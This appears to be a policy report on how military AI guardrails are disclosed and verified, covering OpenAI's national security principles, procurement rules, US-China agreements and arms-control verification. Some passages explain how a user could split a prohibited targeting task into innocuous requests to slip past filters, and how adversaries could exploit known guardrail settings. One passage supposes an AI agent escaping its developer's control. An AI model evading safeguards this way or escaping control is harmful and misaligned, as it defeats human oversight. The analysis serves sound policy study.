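Open weights help the military buyer more than the public. The Federal News Network commentary *The Pentagon is rewriting how it buys AI* (2026) argues that "inspectable" open-weight models let the government test for bias and enforce its rules of engagement, while closed models may leave it using tools it doesn't fully understand. With open weights, the buyer can run any test it likes, though it can't read the model's rules from the weights. But no supplier remains in a position to notice misuse, which is a loss for the public.

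OpenAI claims that other laboratories have "reduced or removed their safety guardrails" for national security work and rely mainly on usage policies. It names no company and gives no evidence, and it was competing with them for the same customer. Its rivals could respond by publishing how often the public and government versions of their models refuse the same unclassified questions. This would reveal nothing about operations.

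### OpenAI's promises, and who could detect a breach

On July 8, 2026, OpenAI published five pages of principles for its national security partnerships. They apply to its existing Pentagon work and to future deals, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026). The company says it will support government uses that benefit people, will prefer partners who share its values, and will strengthen democratic institutions and keep humans accountable. It also lists four kinds of use it will not support.

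| OpenAI will not support | Who could best detect a breach | What might stop them |
|---|---|---|
| Mass domestic surveillance | OpenAI's filters and cleared staff; the agency's lawyers | A query about one person can look the same whether or not it is lawful |
| High-stakes decisions about individuals without human judgment | The agency; a court, if the person sues | The person may never learn that a model was involved |
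| Use of force without human judgment | The military command, from its own logs | OpenAI sees requests and answers, but not the officer's thinking |
| Evading the law or oversight | Inspectors general, congressional staff, whistleblowers | People who are hiding something will keep it out of the records |

OpenAI defines the third of these more loosely than its February red line suggests. Appropriate judgment "does not require a human decision on every discrete system action", though people must decide on the type of target, time limit, area and other constraints. Under this wording, a commander might use software to find and attack armoured vehicles in a ten-kilometre box for one hour. OpenAI says it would give such a system "heightened scrutiny", but doesn't rule it out. News coverage has tended to repeat the simpler red line. As late as November, Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline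 Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) described the principles as barring the military from using the technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems".

The principles are demanding about human judgment. OpenAI says it must be "meaningful in practice, not merely formal", and recognises that reviewers may defer to a system or lack the time to assess its output. A breach would leave evidence. For example, a log showing that an officer approved 200 suggested targets in an hour and rejected none would be strong evidence that the review was a formality. But the military holds that log, and OpenAI doesn't say it would get to see it.

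Even where the company can read the traffic, it may not understand what the requests are for. A targeting process can consist of a hundred small requests to translate a message, summarise a report or compare two photographs, each of which would pass a sensible filter. A user could also deliberately split a prohibited task this way. In February OpenAI said its cloud arrangement would let it "independently verify that these red lines are not crossed". In July it wrote that in highly sensitive environments "our visibility may appropriately be limited". Both statements could be true if they refer to different deployments, but OpenAI hasn't said which ones it means.

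OpenAI thinks governments should oversee how its technology is used. It promises to structure high-risk deployments so that officials with the right authority and access can see that use, with audit logs or misuse filters where the risk warrants them. In *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (2026), OpenAI offers oversight bodies $5 million in training, technical support and credits. It also plans to pilot tools for examining the inputs, outputs and tool use behind a government decision. These tools could make breaches much easier to find, but the findings will be available "only to authorized government officials".

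The company also expects its decisions on individual cases to build up into "case law" that clarifies what the principles mean. OpenAI promises to share this case law "with the company" but, unlike a court, does not promise to publish it. Outsiders will therefore read the same five pages next year without knowing how staff have interpreted them. If OpenAI did discover a breach, the remedy it names in its February announcement is to terminate the contract. The Pentagon could probably tolerate that, since seven other companies have signed up for the same networks.

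### The companies in between

Soldiers often use a language model through software made by a company other than the model's developer. Palantir provides models from several developers through its own interface, data connections and access controls, and Anduril builds autonomous drones and the command software that links them. Such integrators can add a system prompt, a filter or a fine-tuned component. They can also decide which data the model receives and whether its answer goes to an analyst or directly into a list of targets.

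Palantir advertises detailed user permissions and audit logs, so the public knows that its products can include these guardrails. Neither company appears to have published test results showing how well such controls work in a military deployment. A developer's system card wouldn't show this either, because the developer tested the model without the integrator's additions.

Split responsibility can also leave a guardrail missing, because the developer may expect the integrator to block misuse while the integrator expects the model to refuse. A similar misunderstanding about Maven seems to have preceded the Minab strike.

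Spending records don't always show which software a military is buying, and without knowing that, outsiders can't ask about its limits. On August 4 the deputy defense secretary told officials to spend up to $244 million on Palantir's services by the end of March 2027, according to Federal News Network's *Pentagon wants to spend millions on Palantir with few details* (2026). His draft memo mentioned munitions production but named no particular program or contract. A Pentagon official called it a routine planning directive.

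### What the buyer may demand

American civilian agencies have a fairly good tool for finding out about these hidden layers, though it was designed for another purpose. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), a White House Office of Management and Budget memorandum known as M-26-04, tells agencies how to carry out President Trump's order against "woke AI". Language models that the government buys must be "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. To judge that, a buyer needs to know what shapes a model's answers.

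In every request for bids, agencies must ask for the supplier's acceptable use policy, a model, system or data card, guidance for users and a way to report bad outputs. An agency that wants more can ask about system prompts, the kinds of output that filters restrict, the results of bias tests, and changes made to satisfy any government other than the US federal government. If the vendor didn't develop the model, the agency can ask what classifiers, prompts, fine-tuning or filters the vendor has added, and the answer could reveal everything an integrator contributed. Vought advises agencies to avoid demanding model weights where possible.

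The rules do not apply to national security systems, which by law include systems for intelligence work, command and control of forces, weapons and classified information. These are most of the systems this report covers. Vought only encourages agencies to apply the rules to them where practicable. For everything else, he refers agencies to Pentagon guidance, including Directive 3000.09 and the responsible-AI plan whose patchy progress federal auditors described in October.

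The Pentagon followed with three contract templates on October 20, 2026, according to Harper (2026) in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*. They are a form for choosing which disclosures to request, language for soliciting bids, and clauses for the contract itself. A contractor has 15 business days to respond to a written notice about an output that seems to break the rules, and the provisions also apply to subcontractors, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*. Compliance with the underlying policy is mandatory, but each part of the department may tailor the wording. According to The Vanguard USA, Harper's report doesn't establish how the templates treat national security systems.

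Hickok (2026) objects that M-26-04 lets vendors evaluate themselves and subjects existing contracts to little scrutiny. Lyskawa (2026), in *DOD's New AI Procurement Guidance Could Stifle Competition*, reports that officials could apply the Pentagon's broad language unevenly and so deter smaller firms. R Street Institute's *Tech leader* raises the question of what "objectivity" would mean when a model assesses an adversary's intentions or recommends targeting priorities. A model that passes tests for political bias could still propose a school as a target.

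The disclosures would still be useful, because a filter that blocks targeting advice belongs in the same documents as one that suppresses political opinions. But the disclosures would go to the buyer, not the public, and the memorandum expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

The Pentagon will need this information more as it removes its suppliers' restrictions. *Governance as a “Blocker”* argues that "any lawful use" clauses shift risk management from the company to the government. In March, the Pentagon asked industry for a system that could test any vendor's model on unclassified, secret and top secret work, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek AI Evaluation Harness, Benchmark Proposals*. The system is supposed to monitor models continuously and use benchmarks that resist gaming. If it works, the government could have the evaluations of military versions that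 no company has published, though it would probably classify many of the results.

### Laws that stop short of military use

The European Union's AI Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever supplies them. A company that also sells the same general-purpose model to civilians in Europe still has duties under the Act for that product, so European regulators may receive a lot of documentation on the civilian version but none on the version an army uses.

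American state laws have a similar gap. California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model, but they may redact material to protect national security. OpenAI has since told California's governor that it supports "effective shutdown controls" and annual independent audits, according to Broadband Breakfast. An auditor under state law could examine how the company builds and tests its models, but would need a federal security clearance, which California can't grant, to examine them on a classified network.

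Two Senate bills would go further and require suppliers to report problems. Republican Jim Banks and Democrat Kirsten Gillibrand introduced one of them, S. 5601, on September 29. According to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security*, it would cover companies that have or are seeking at least $100 million in Pentagon AI contracts. The companies must also have spent $1 billion on AI research in three years, or use a model from a company that did. The second option would cover large integrators.

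These suppliers would have to describe their security measures and, at least every 90 days, recertify that the information is accurate. They would also have to report serious national security incidents, such as the theft of model weights, within 72 hours of discovery, and material vulnerabilities or worrying model behaviour within seven days, according to Vincent. The defense secretary would have a week to pass the reports of serious incidents to the armed services committees.

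Gillibrand's earlier bill, the U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), is more useful on guardrails. It defines a reportable incident to include unauthorised changes to system prompts or safety filters, the discovery of a backdoor (behaviour deliberately hidden in a system until a specific trigger appears), and dangerous model behaviour that the supplier hadn't disclosed. The Pentagon would have to notify the two committees and summarise its tests and safeguards 15 days before first deploying a high-consequence category of AI, such as support for lethal targeting. In extraordinary circumstances, it could wait until 48 hours after deployment.

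Another proposal, the HALO Act, would require new reviews when an AI weapon's capabilities change significantly and would protect whistleblowers, according to MeriTalk's *Democratic Lawmakers Introduce Bills To Curb Pentagon AI Use*. None of these bills had become law by the autumn. Even if they pass, the reports would go to officials and legislators, who would decide what to release to the public. Communication between suppliers and Congress is also in dispute. Tillipman (2026), in *Trump’s contractor gag order is an affront to Congressional oversight*, attacks a November executive order on contractors and warns of harm to the public.

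### Chinese models in military use

Chinese companies also supply models that their country's military uses, but the evidence for particular uses varies widely in quality. The best evidence comes from the PLA's own tenders. Reuters reported in October 2025 that it had found a dozen from that year that mentioned DeepSeek and one that mentioned Qwen, Alibaba's family of models. These tenders are evidence that the PLA wants the models, but not that it uses them.

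In 2024, researchers with ties to the PLA described ChatBIT, a military question-answering tool built on Meta's Llama even though Meta's terms forbade military use. The paper is strong evidence that the experiment took place, but only weak evidence that the tool was deployed. It also shows that a licence does little to prevent military use once anyone can download the weights.

Claims from sellers deserve more caution. In early 2025 the state-owned arms maker Norinco showed a combat-support vehicle that reportedly ran on DeepSeek, but a display vehicle can carry the DeepSeek name while using little of its software. The Cipher Brief cites an analysis by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, that DeepSeek has become part of the PLA's effort to modernise its healthcare. This is plausible, but we can't infer anything about targeting from a model's use in army hospitals.

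American accusations against Chinese companies are the weakest kind of evidence unless documents accompany them. The Cipher Brief reports that the Pentagon added Alibaba and Baidu to its list of Chinese military companies in February 2026. The listing reflects an official judgment about the companies' ties, but doesn't identify any model in service. In November 2025, the *Financial Times* reported a White House allegation that Alibaba had helped the Chinese military act against American targets, which Alibaba has denied. The Federal News Network commentary says that Chinese firms' technology supports target recognition, war-gaming and command and control, but it names no system or contract.

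DeepSeek and Alibaba have released the weights of many models along with technical reports, which lets foreign researchers look for security flaws and measure refusals directly. But the companies disclose almost nothing about military customers. Neither seems to have published a usage policy for the PLA, or a description or evaluation of a military version.

DeepSeek's older licences prohibited military use "in any way". In January 2025 it released its R1 model under a standard open-source licence with no such restriction. The change may have had nothing to do with the PLA, since many developers prefer that licence for its simplicity. A PLA unit can download the weights and run them on its own machines without telling DeepSeek, so military use doesn't prove that DeepSeek cooperated.

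Outsiders can therefore test the public weights more thoroughly than they can test ChatGPT, but they don't know what the PLA has done to its copy. Carlos Perez of the security firm TrustedSec told The Cipher Brief that China also operates models that aren't publicly available. Foreigners have neither the weights nor a system card for those models.

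## Why do rival militaries reveal so little, and what have they agreed to tell each other?

Neither the PLA nor the Pentagon has offered to let the other's testers examine its models, though such access could end much of the guesswork about them. Habit and embarrassment probably explain some of this reluctance, but even a government with excellent safeguards would have sound military reasons to refuse, because access that lets testers confirm a safeguard usually lets them see other things too.

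### Proof that exposes weakness

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states avoid arms control partly because inspections can expose them to attack. An inspector who visits a base to confirm that it holds no banned missiles also learns the base's layout, which would help in an attack on it. The usual explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman think this is incomplete, because a state could remove that fear by letting its rival inspect.

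In their model, one state might arm while another monitors it. A deal between them must meet two requirements. The transparency requirement is that monitoring must catch cheating often enough that cheating isn't worthwhile. The security requirement is that monitoring must not give the monitoring state such a large military advantage that it would rather attack, or build up its own forces, than keep the deal. If no level of monitoring meets both requirements, the states cannot make a deal, even though both would save money by making one.

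If we ignore the discount that states apply to future gains, the transparency requirement looks like this:

(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λ × G − k

The right side is the temptation to cheat. It equals the chance λ that a secret programme succeeds in a given period, times the gain G from success, minus the programme's cost k. The left side is the expected punishment. S is the largest reward the watching state can offer for compliance, and so the most it can take away. It takes the reward away if the programme succeeds, since everyone then finds out, or if the programme hasn't succeeded yet but monitors detect it, which they do with probability τ.

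Suppose that λ is 10 percent, G is 100, k is 2 and S is 20 (all invented). The temptation is then 8, and monitors need to catch at least a third of the programmes that haven't yet succeeded. A deal is possible only if the watching state can do that without learning enough to make an attack attractive.

Coe and Vaynman had weapons programmes in mind, but we can treat secretly removing a guardrail as a form of arming. The comparison is imperfect because they assume that the arming state makes only modest progress in any one period, so the other side can react in time. An administrator who disables a filter in minutes may leave the other side no time to respond.

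They test the theory on three historical cases. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but still obstructed the most intrusive inspections, because it believed the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never reassured the outside world, which contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have revealed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them because it worried about Germany. The most successful agreement of the period covered only the construction of capital ships (the largest warships), which spies could count without inspections. During the Cold War, the superpowers mostly limited weapons that each could monitor by itself.

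Iraq also shows how a refusal to disclose can be misread. It had hidden most of its biological weapons programme for years after the 1991 Gulf War and planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended, so foreigners had good reason to think it was hiding weapons again. They were wrong, but Iraq had behaved much as it would have if it were hiding them. The PLA's silence about its AI is hard to interpret for the same reason.

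The theory also helps explain why the United States discloses more than China. According to Coe and Vaynman, inspections harm a state less if it has a free press and keeps few secrets near what is being inspected, because outsiders already know much of what inspectors could find. A Chinese officer who shows a foreigner the PLA's test procedures may also reveal corruption, poor training or disagreements within the army. An American officer might reveal similar things, but federal auditors have already published some of them.

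### Where AI belongs among other weapons

Some weapons are easier to inspect safely than others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) traces much of the difference to two properties of the technology. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell its military uses from its civilian ones. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use it. When military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, inspectors have to look closely to detect cheating. If the technology is also highly integrated, a close look will expose many other secrets.

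They applied this to 24 weapon technologies, with the following pattern:

| | Niche uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish | Long-range missiles from the 1970s: few technical obstacles to agreement | Warships and aircraft: agreements that rely on national intelligence or limited access |
| Hard to distinguish | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons and recent space technology: almost no agreements |

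Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right corner the "dead zone", and military AI as a whole seems to belong there. A data centre that runs a targeting model looks much like one that runs a customer-service chatbot, and the two may even run the same model. An operator can switch the model from one job to the other by changing the system prompt, so there is no slow conversion for a satellite to photograph. Integration is also very high, since copying a model costs almost nothing and staff across the Pentagon already use the GenAI.mil platform. Foreign inspectors checking how the platform handled targeting could also learn about logistics, personnel and intelligence sources.

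This placement is an inference, because Vaynman and Volpe's analysis excludes much of military AI. They left out technologies that serve only as components of weapons or that improve other weapons. They expect most of these technologies to be hard to distinguish and highly integrated, and note that states have not agreed to limit them. But they also point out that states would gain little from limiting many of them, so the lack of agreements doesn't show that inspection was the obstacle.

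A particular guardrail may also be easier to verify than AI in general. The rule that a human decides whether to launch nuclear weapons involves few people and systems, and they are largely separate from the rest of the armed forces. The theory predicts that states could accept close inspection of these systems more readily than inspection of every language model on a military network. They could still refuse, because nuclear command systems contain some of a state's most dangerous secrets.

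Arms control can depend on domestic politics as well as technology. According to New Books Network, Jane Vaynman's 2026 book *Enemies in Agreement* argues that uncertainty from domestic political change, such as a new leader or social unrest, can make arms control possible.

### How an enemy can use a disclosed guardrail

Disclosing a military AI's guardrails carries a risk that disclosing missile counts doesn't, because an enemy who knows the system's limits can plan around them. For example, a navy could hide its patrol boats among a fishing fleet if it knew the system wouldn't fire near civilian vessels.

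An enemy who knows that a drone will not fire within 200 metres of a marked clinic can park a rocket launcher 150 metres away from one. A weapon that breaks off its attack when it loses radio contact is usually safer, but it gives the enemy a reason to buy jammers. If software passes every identification below 90 percent confidence to a human, the enemy can drape its trucks in just enough netting to keep the software's confidence at 85 percent. The trucks are still vulnerable, but the human reviewers may face hundreds of doubtful cases an hour. An enemy could defeat a one-hour limit on an attack by staying under cover for an hour.

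In each case, an enemy trying to evade the guardrail benefits mostly from knowing its exact setting, which is often also the most useful fact for checking it. Everyone knows that the law of armed conflict protects hospitals and prohibits armies from using them as shields, so a government gives away little by announcing that its software avoids them. It gives away more by publishing the distance the software keeps from them. A rival who wants to verify the guardrail also needs that distance, because a claim as vague as "avoids hospitals" is hard to test.

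Test results are sometimes an exception. A navy could reveal that its uncrewed boats failed to stop on command in 3 of 2,000 trials without saying what caused the failures. An enemy would have trouble exploiting that number, although it might try to work out the cause.

Some guardrails work better when the other side knows about them. If an uncrewed patrol boat always keeps 500 metres from other ships, a foreign frigate captain who knows this can tell that a boat at 600 metres isn't starting an attack run. But in a war, an enemy who knew the rule could block a channel with fishing boats, because the patrol boat wouldn't go past them. A navy might sensibly publish such a rule for peacetime and keep its wartime settings secret. Its rival could then predict how the boat would behave in peacetime but would know very little about what it would do in a war.

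### Two states that would both lose from inspection

Two governments can refuse inspections even when neither is hiding a violation. For example, two identical states might be considering whether to let each other examine the guardrails on their targeting software. Each expects to gain 12 from inspecting the other and to lose 15 from being inspected. (The units are arbitrary and the numbers invented.) A mutual agreement would leave each state 3 worse off, so both refuse.

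Now suppose the states can let inspectors see evidence that a rule works without showing them target lists or the sensors' weak points. The inspectors learn a little less, so each state's gain falls from 12 to 10. Its loss falls further, from 15 to 7.5, because the details now hidden caused much of the damage. Each state now has a net gain of 2.5, so agreement becomes possible.

The filter has to remove more harm than benefit. If it halved both, each state would gain 6 and lose 7.5, so both would still refuse. Whether anyone can build a filter selective enough for AI is a technical question.

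Even when an agreement is possible, each state has a reason to break it. Each would do best by inspecting its rival and then refusing inspection itself, in which case it would gain 10 and the other would lose 7.5. The states could reduce this risk by inspecting each other at the same time, or by repeatedly exchanging small amounts of access so that either can stop if the other does. In the Coe and Vaynman appendix, the main results still hold when both sides can arm.

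Real rivals differ. If one state is more secretive and would lose 12 even from filtered access, it ends up 2 worse off and refuses. The more open state, still 2.5 ahead, could offer it something worth between 2 and 2.5, perhaps a trade concession. That range is so narrow that a small error in either side's estimate would be enough to ruin the deal.

### Can better monitoring make agreement harder?

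Daley argued in 2026 that better monitoring can narrow the room for agreement. This could happen in the example of the two states. Suppose a new tool lets inspectors examine a system more thoroughly, which raises the gain from filtered access from 10 to 11. If the tool also exposes weaknesses that the old one missed, and this raises the loss from 7.5 to 12, both states will reject an agreement they would have accepted before.

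In Coe and Vaynman's model, more access always makes cheating easier to detect, but past some point the watching state can learn so much that it prefers to exploit the information. Better monitoring that reveals only cheating avoids this problem. Coe and Vaynman show that if monitoring did not affect the military balance, the two sides could always reach a deal.

Better monitoring did not prevent the superpowers from agreeing to limit ballistic missiles, which counts against a stronger version of Daley's claim. They failed to agree on a freeze in 1964 but agreed to limits in the 1970s, after satellite surveillance had improved. Coe and Vaynman treat this as a case in which better monitoring made an agreement possible. Vaynman and Volpe accept that satellites helped, but argue that military missiles had also become easier to tell apart from civilian space rockets.

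Daley's worry applies more strongly to AI. A photograph of a missile silo helps an analyst count missiles, but not reprogram them. A spy who gets far enough into a military network to read a system prompt may also be able to change the prompt or steal the model. If a state learned that its rival had this kind of access, it would probably try to shut the rival out before discussing an agreement. So the claim seems right only about monitoring that also opens a route to attack.

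### Reasons to reveal, and reasons to exaggerate

Secrecy also has drawbacks. A rival that can't tell whether a drone will stop at a border may assume the worst and shoot it down, or put its own forces on alert. A state with good safeguards can lower this risk by describing them. Accidents are also less likely if foreign sailors and pilots know how its uncrewed systems behave. Allies want to know what they are joining, particularly if their own courts could examine a joint strike.

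But a state without good safeguards can make the same statements. It may want to calm a rival while it builds up its forces, persuade an ally to share intelligence, or help its arms makers sell abroad. A government that fears that a surprise attack could kill its leaders might instead hint that its weapons will retaliate without them, even if a human still has to give the order.

Political scientists call a message a costly signal if sending it would hurt a dishonest sender more than an honest one. A press release saying that a navy's drone boats stop when they lose radio contact isn't a costly signal, because the navy can issue it just as easily if the claim is false. Inviting foreign officers to jam one of the boats at sea is a costly signal, because a navy whose boats don't stop risks a public failure, while one whose boats do stop loses only a little secrecy. Even then, the demonstration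 is evidence about one boat on one day, and the navy might have prepared that boat specially.

Domestic law can also make false claims risky. A defence minister who faces prosecution for misleading parliament takes a greater risk by making a false statement there than by making it to a rival's ambassador. Favourable reports also deserve more trust when they come from auditors who sometimes embarrass their own government. If GAO, after its critical October audit, found that a safeguard worked, foreigners would have some reason to believe it.

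### What governments have agreed so far

Governments that can't agree on limits can still agree on confidence-building measures, such as notifications, data exchanges and hotlines, which reduce mistrust without limiting anyone's weapons. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules for how their warships should signal and manoeuvre near each other, and neither had to give up a ship or explain how its radar worked. Governments have committed to even less in the recent agreements on military AI.

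| Agreement | Participants | Duty to disclose or prove anything |
|---|---|---|
| Political declaration, 2023 | Nearly 60 states by late 2024, without China or Russia | A non-binding promise to release "appropriate information" |
| Military AI summits, 2023 to 2026 | Different groups of states each time | None |
| Statement on nuclear decisions, November 2024 | United States and China | None |
| AI incident channel, September 2026 | United States and China | Warnings about serious incidents, on terms not yet public |
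| Understanding on military AI, November 2026 | United States and China, according to a US official | None known |
| Weapons convention mandate, November 2026 | 128 parties | None |

The United States launched its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and revised it that November. States that endorse it say they will carry out legal reviews, have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses, test their systems, and be able to switch off any that behave in unintended ways. They also promise to release appropriate information about how they do this, but each government decides what is appropriate, and a short web page might be enough. The declaration calls for methods and documentation that a state's own defence personnel can audit, but it gives foreigners no right to see the audits.

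The United States and China, the two most important military AI powers, stopped endorsing the texts produced by international summits on military AI as those texts became more specific. The first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, held in The Hague in February 2023, produced a "call to action" that both countries endorsed. The second, in Seoul in September 2024, produced a more detailed "blueprint" that the United States endorsed but China did not. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the final declaration, and neither the United States nor China did. The signatories encouraged one another to share information about national oversight, but only where national security allowed. None of the three texts is binding.

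In November 2024, President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States had already published a policy to that effect, so the main news was China's agreement. The statement covers the decision itself but leaves open how much AI may shape the information a leader sees. A president with six minutes to respond to a false warning from an AI system would still be making a human decision. The two governments promised no inspections, data or descriptions of their launch procedures, so the statement gives neither a way to check the other's compliance.

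#### The incident channel and the Shenzhen meeting

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a formal dialogue on AI and an "incident line" for warnings. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they wanted to discuss protocols and agree on the leading dangers, such as uncontrollable agents and hackers who don't work for any state, according to *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*. These dangers threaten both governments, which makes them a sensible place to start and an easier subject than guardrails on weapons.

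A state that warns a rival about an AI incident also admits that one of its safeguards has failed. If a Chinese agent escaped its developer's control and began probing American power stations, China would have good reason to call, because Washington might otherwise take the probing for an attack. But if a PLA targeting system mistook ferries for warships during an exercise and no foreigner noticed, China would have little reason to tell anyone. The channel is therefore likely to carry more information about failures that cross borders than about failures inside an army.

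Two months later, nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). On November 19, Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reported that the two sides were due to settle the details in the coming days. Bessent also expected the countries to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Such an exchange could improve both countries' tests, but it would not show whether a particular military system had passed them.

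Officials had planned to hold the next round of talks in Shenzhen in November. President Donald Trump and Xi met there on November 19, and Bessent had said beforehand that their meeting would advance the dialogue, according to HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026). It is less clear whether officials held a separate round on AI. In remarks after the trip, Bessent described an agreement between the leaders but no separate session, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

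Bessent described that agreement in more than one way. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. The first version could require a person to take part in each choice of target, while the last would allow a general to order an offensive and leave the software to pick every target in it.

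China's account was vaguer still. The state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), said Xi told Trump that the countries should work together to prevent AI security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control". That statement doesn't mention weapons. The White House had not yet published its own account when HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* appeared. Without an agreed text, each government could honour the understanding as it remembers it and still accuse the other of breaking it. On the day of the meeting, Trump said he opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

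#### Two more years at the weapons convention

The widest talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict arms such as mines and blinding lasers. A group of experts agreed in September 2026 on elements of a possible instrument on autonomous weapons. In October, the Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer proposed 15 days of negotiations in each of 2027 and 2028 to produce a draft protocol (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). That month, 163 states voted for a UN resolution calling for negotiations.

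The convention works by consensus, however, so a single state can block a decision. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to HeadTopics' *UN states agree to develop rules on lethal autonomous weapons*. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how supporters weakened their proposal during the last night of the review conference in Geneva. They began with a "protocol". By about two in the morning, this had become an "instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", which states would "negotiate". Russia still objected, and by half past three the text used "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer included the prohibitions and restrictions.

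Early on November 21, the parties agreed to spend two years drawing up an instrument by consensus. The expert group will also recommend whether it should be legally binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said that the path to a binding treaty was still open, Anews reported. In Løvold's view, the process gives Russia and the United States a veto over any binding outcome. Both descriptions are accurate, since states have a mandate they lacked before but any one of them can block an outcome.

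The mandate doesn't require any state to reveal its autonomous weapons, share its legal reviews or show that a human can stop an attack. Procedural disputes prevented the conference from reviewing how states were implementing the existing convention. If the experts produce a binding protocol, it will be part of that convention, which has no inspectors. States bound by the convention's amended rules on mines file annual reports, but nobody visits their arsenals to check that the reports are accurate.

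## How could one state check another's guardrails without learning its secrets?

Rivals can agree to inspections more easily if inspectors learn little beyond whether the other side obeys a rule. In the late 1980s, the United States and the Soviet Union used a neutron detector for this kind of inspection.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The ban covered the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which could fly 10,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union planned to turn some SS-20 bases into SS-25 bases, and American negotiators worried that a sealed SS-25 canister might contain an SS-20. The SS-20 carried three nuclear warheads and the SS-25 only one, so they emitted different patterns of fast neutrons, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation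 Detection Equipment* explains.

In the summer of 1989, American inspectors took benchmark readings at one base of each kind, and their Soviet escorts confirmed the data. On later visits, inspectors measured the canisters from the outside while the escorts watched. A canister passed if its reading was within 50 percent of the benchmark. Otherwise the Soviets had to open it. The inspectors could also pick one canister at random and have it opened. They learned whether a missile carried one warhead or three, but not how the warheads worked.

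Each side also had to trust the other's instruments. Under the later START treaty, a country had to let the other side buy or examine samples of its radiation detectors before using them for the first time, according to the US State Department's *Procedures for the Use of Radiation Detection Equipment*. That would have made it harder to hide a spying device among them.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) points out that AI has no comparable measurement. The detector worked because the banned missile had a physical feature that the permitted one lacked. Two copies of a targeting model can have the same number of weights, run on the same chips and use the same amount of power, even if only one refuses to propose hospitals as targets. The difference may be one line in a system prompt, or a slight change across billions of weights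 that no inspector could read.

Most arms control has involved much less checking than the INF Treaty did. The Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University (2026) analysed 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found that 40 percent of the weapons they regulated had no oversight. In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues scored 31 agreements from 0 to 100 for how intensively the parties could check compliance. They gave the INF Treaty 53.74 and the Biological Weapons Convention 18.82. They attribute the highest scores to both superpowers having similar reasons to demand rigorous checks, and they expect deep access to be harder to implement and justify for AI.

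### Four things to establish

Suppose a state has promised that its targeting software won't propose hospitals as targets. A rival checking this promise must establish which model is in service, how that model behaves when tested, that nobody has changed it since, and that no undeclared system does the same job without the guardrail. The order matters because even a thorough test of the wrong model wouldn't show whether the state is keeping its promise.

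| What to establish | For an SS-25 base | For a targeting model |
|---|---|---|
| Which system is in service | A neutron reading outside each canister | The weights, system prompt and filters on the machines that staff use |
| How it behaves | The missile's range, known from flight tests | Answers to test questions, which cover only a sample of inputs |
| That nobody has changed it | Repeat visits at short notice | An administrator can change it in minutes |
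| That nothing undeclared exists | Satellites, and sensors at a factory gate | Copies can run on any suitable computer |

At the Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk, American inspectors had to make sure that no SS-20s or SS-20 stages were leaving. Soviet negotiators proposed letting them weigh, measure and scan any rail car large and heavy enough to carry one, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Inspectors could not track an AI model by weighing shipments, because a copy can leave a building through a cable.

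*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem in a similar way and notes that a cheater will choose the violation that is hardest to detect. If inspectors would catch 95 percent of altered models but only 10 percent of undeclared systems, a well-informed cheater would build an undeclared system and have a 10 percent chance of being caught.

### Inspecting the part that fires

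Mittelsteadt proposes a method that avoids reading the model altogether. It applies to rules about what an AI system may control, such as a rule that only a person can order a drone to fire.

The owner first divides the drone into subsystems. Those that release weapons form a "verification zone", where inspectors may examine the code and wiring. The owner can keep other subsystems secret, such as navigation or the operating system, by placing them in "quarantine zones", which inspectors assume contain AI. The inspectors then trace every instruction that reaches the weapon. If a firing command could come from a quarantine zone, the drone fails the inspection. To pass, it might need a checkpoint, a short program that lets the navigation software send coordinates but accepts the command to fire only from the human operator.

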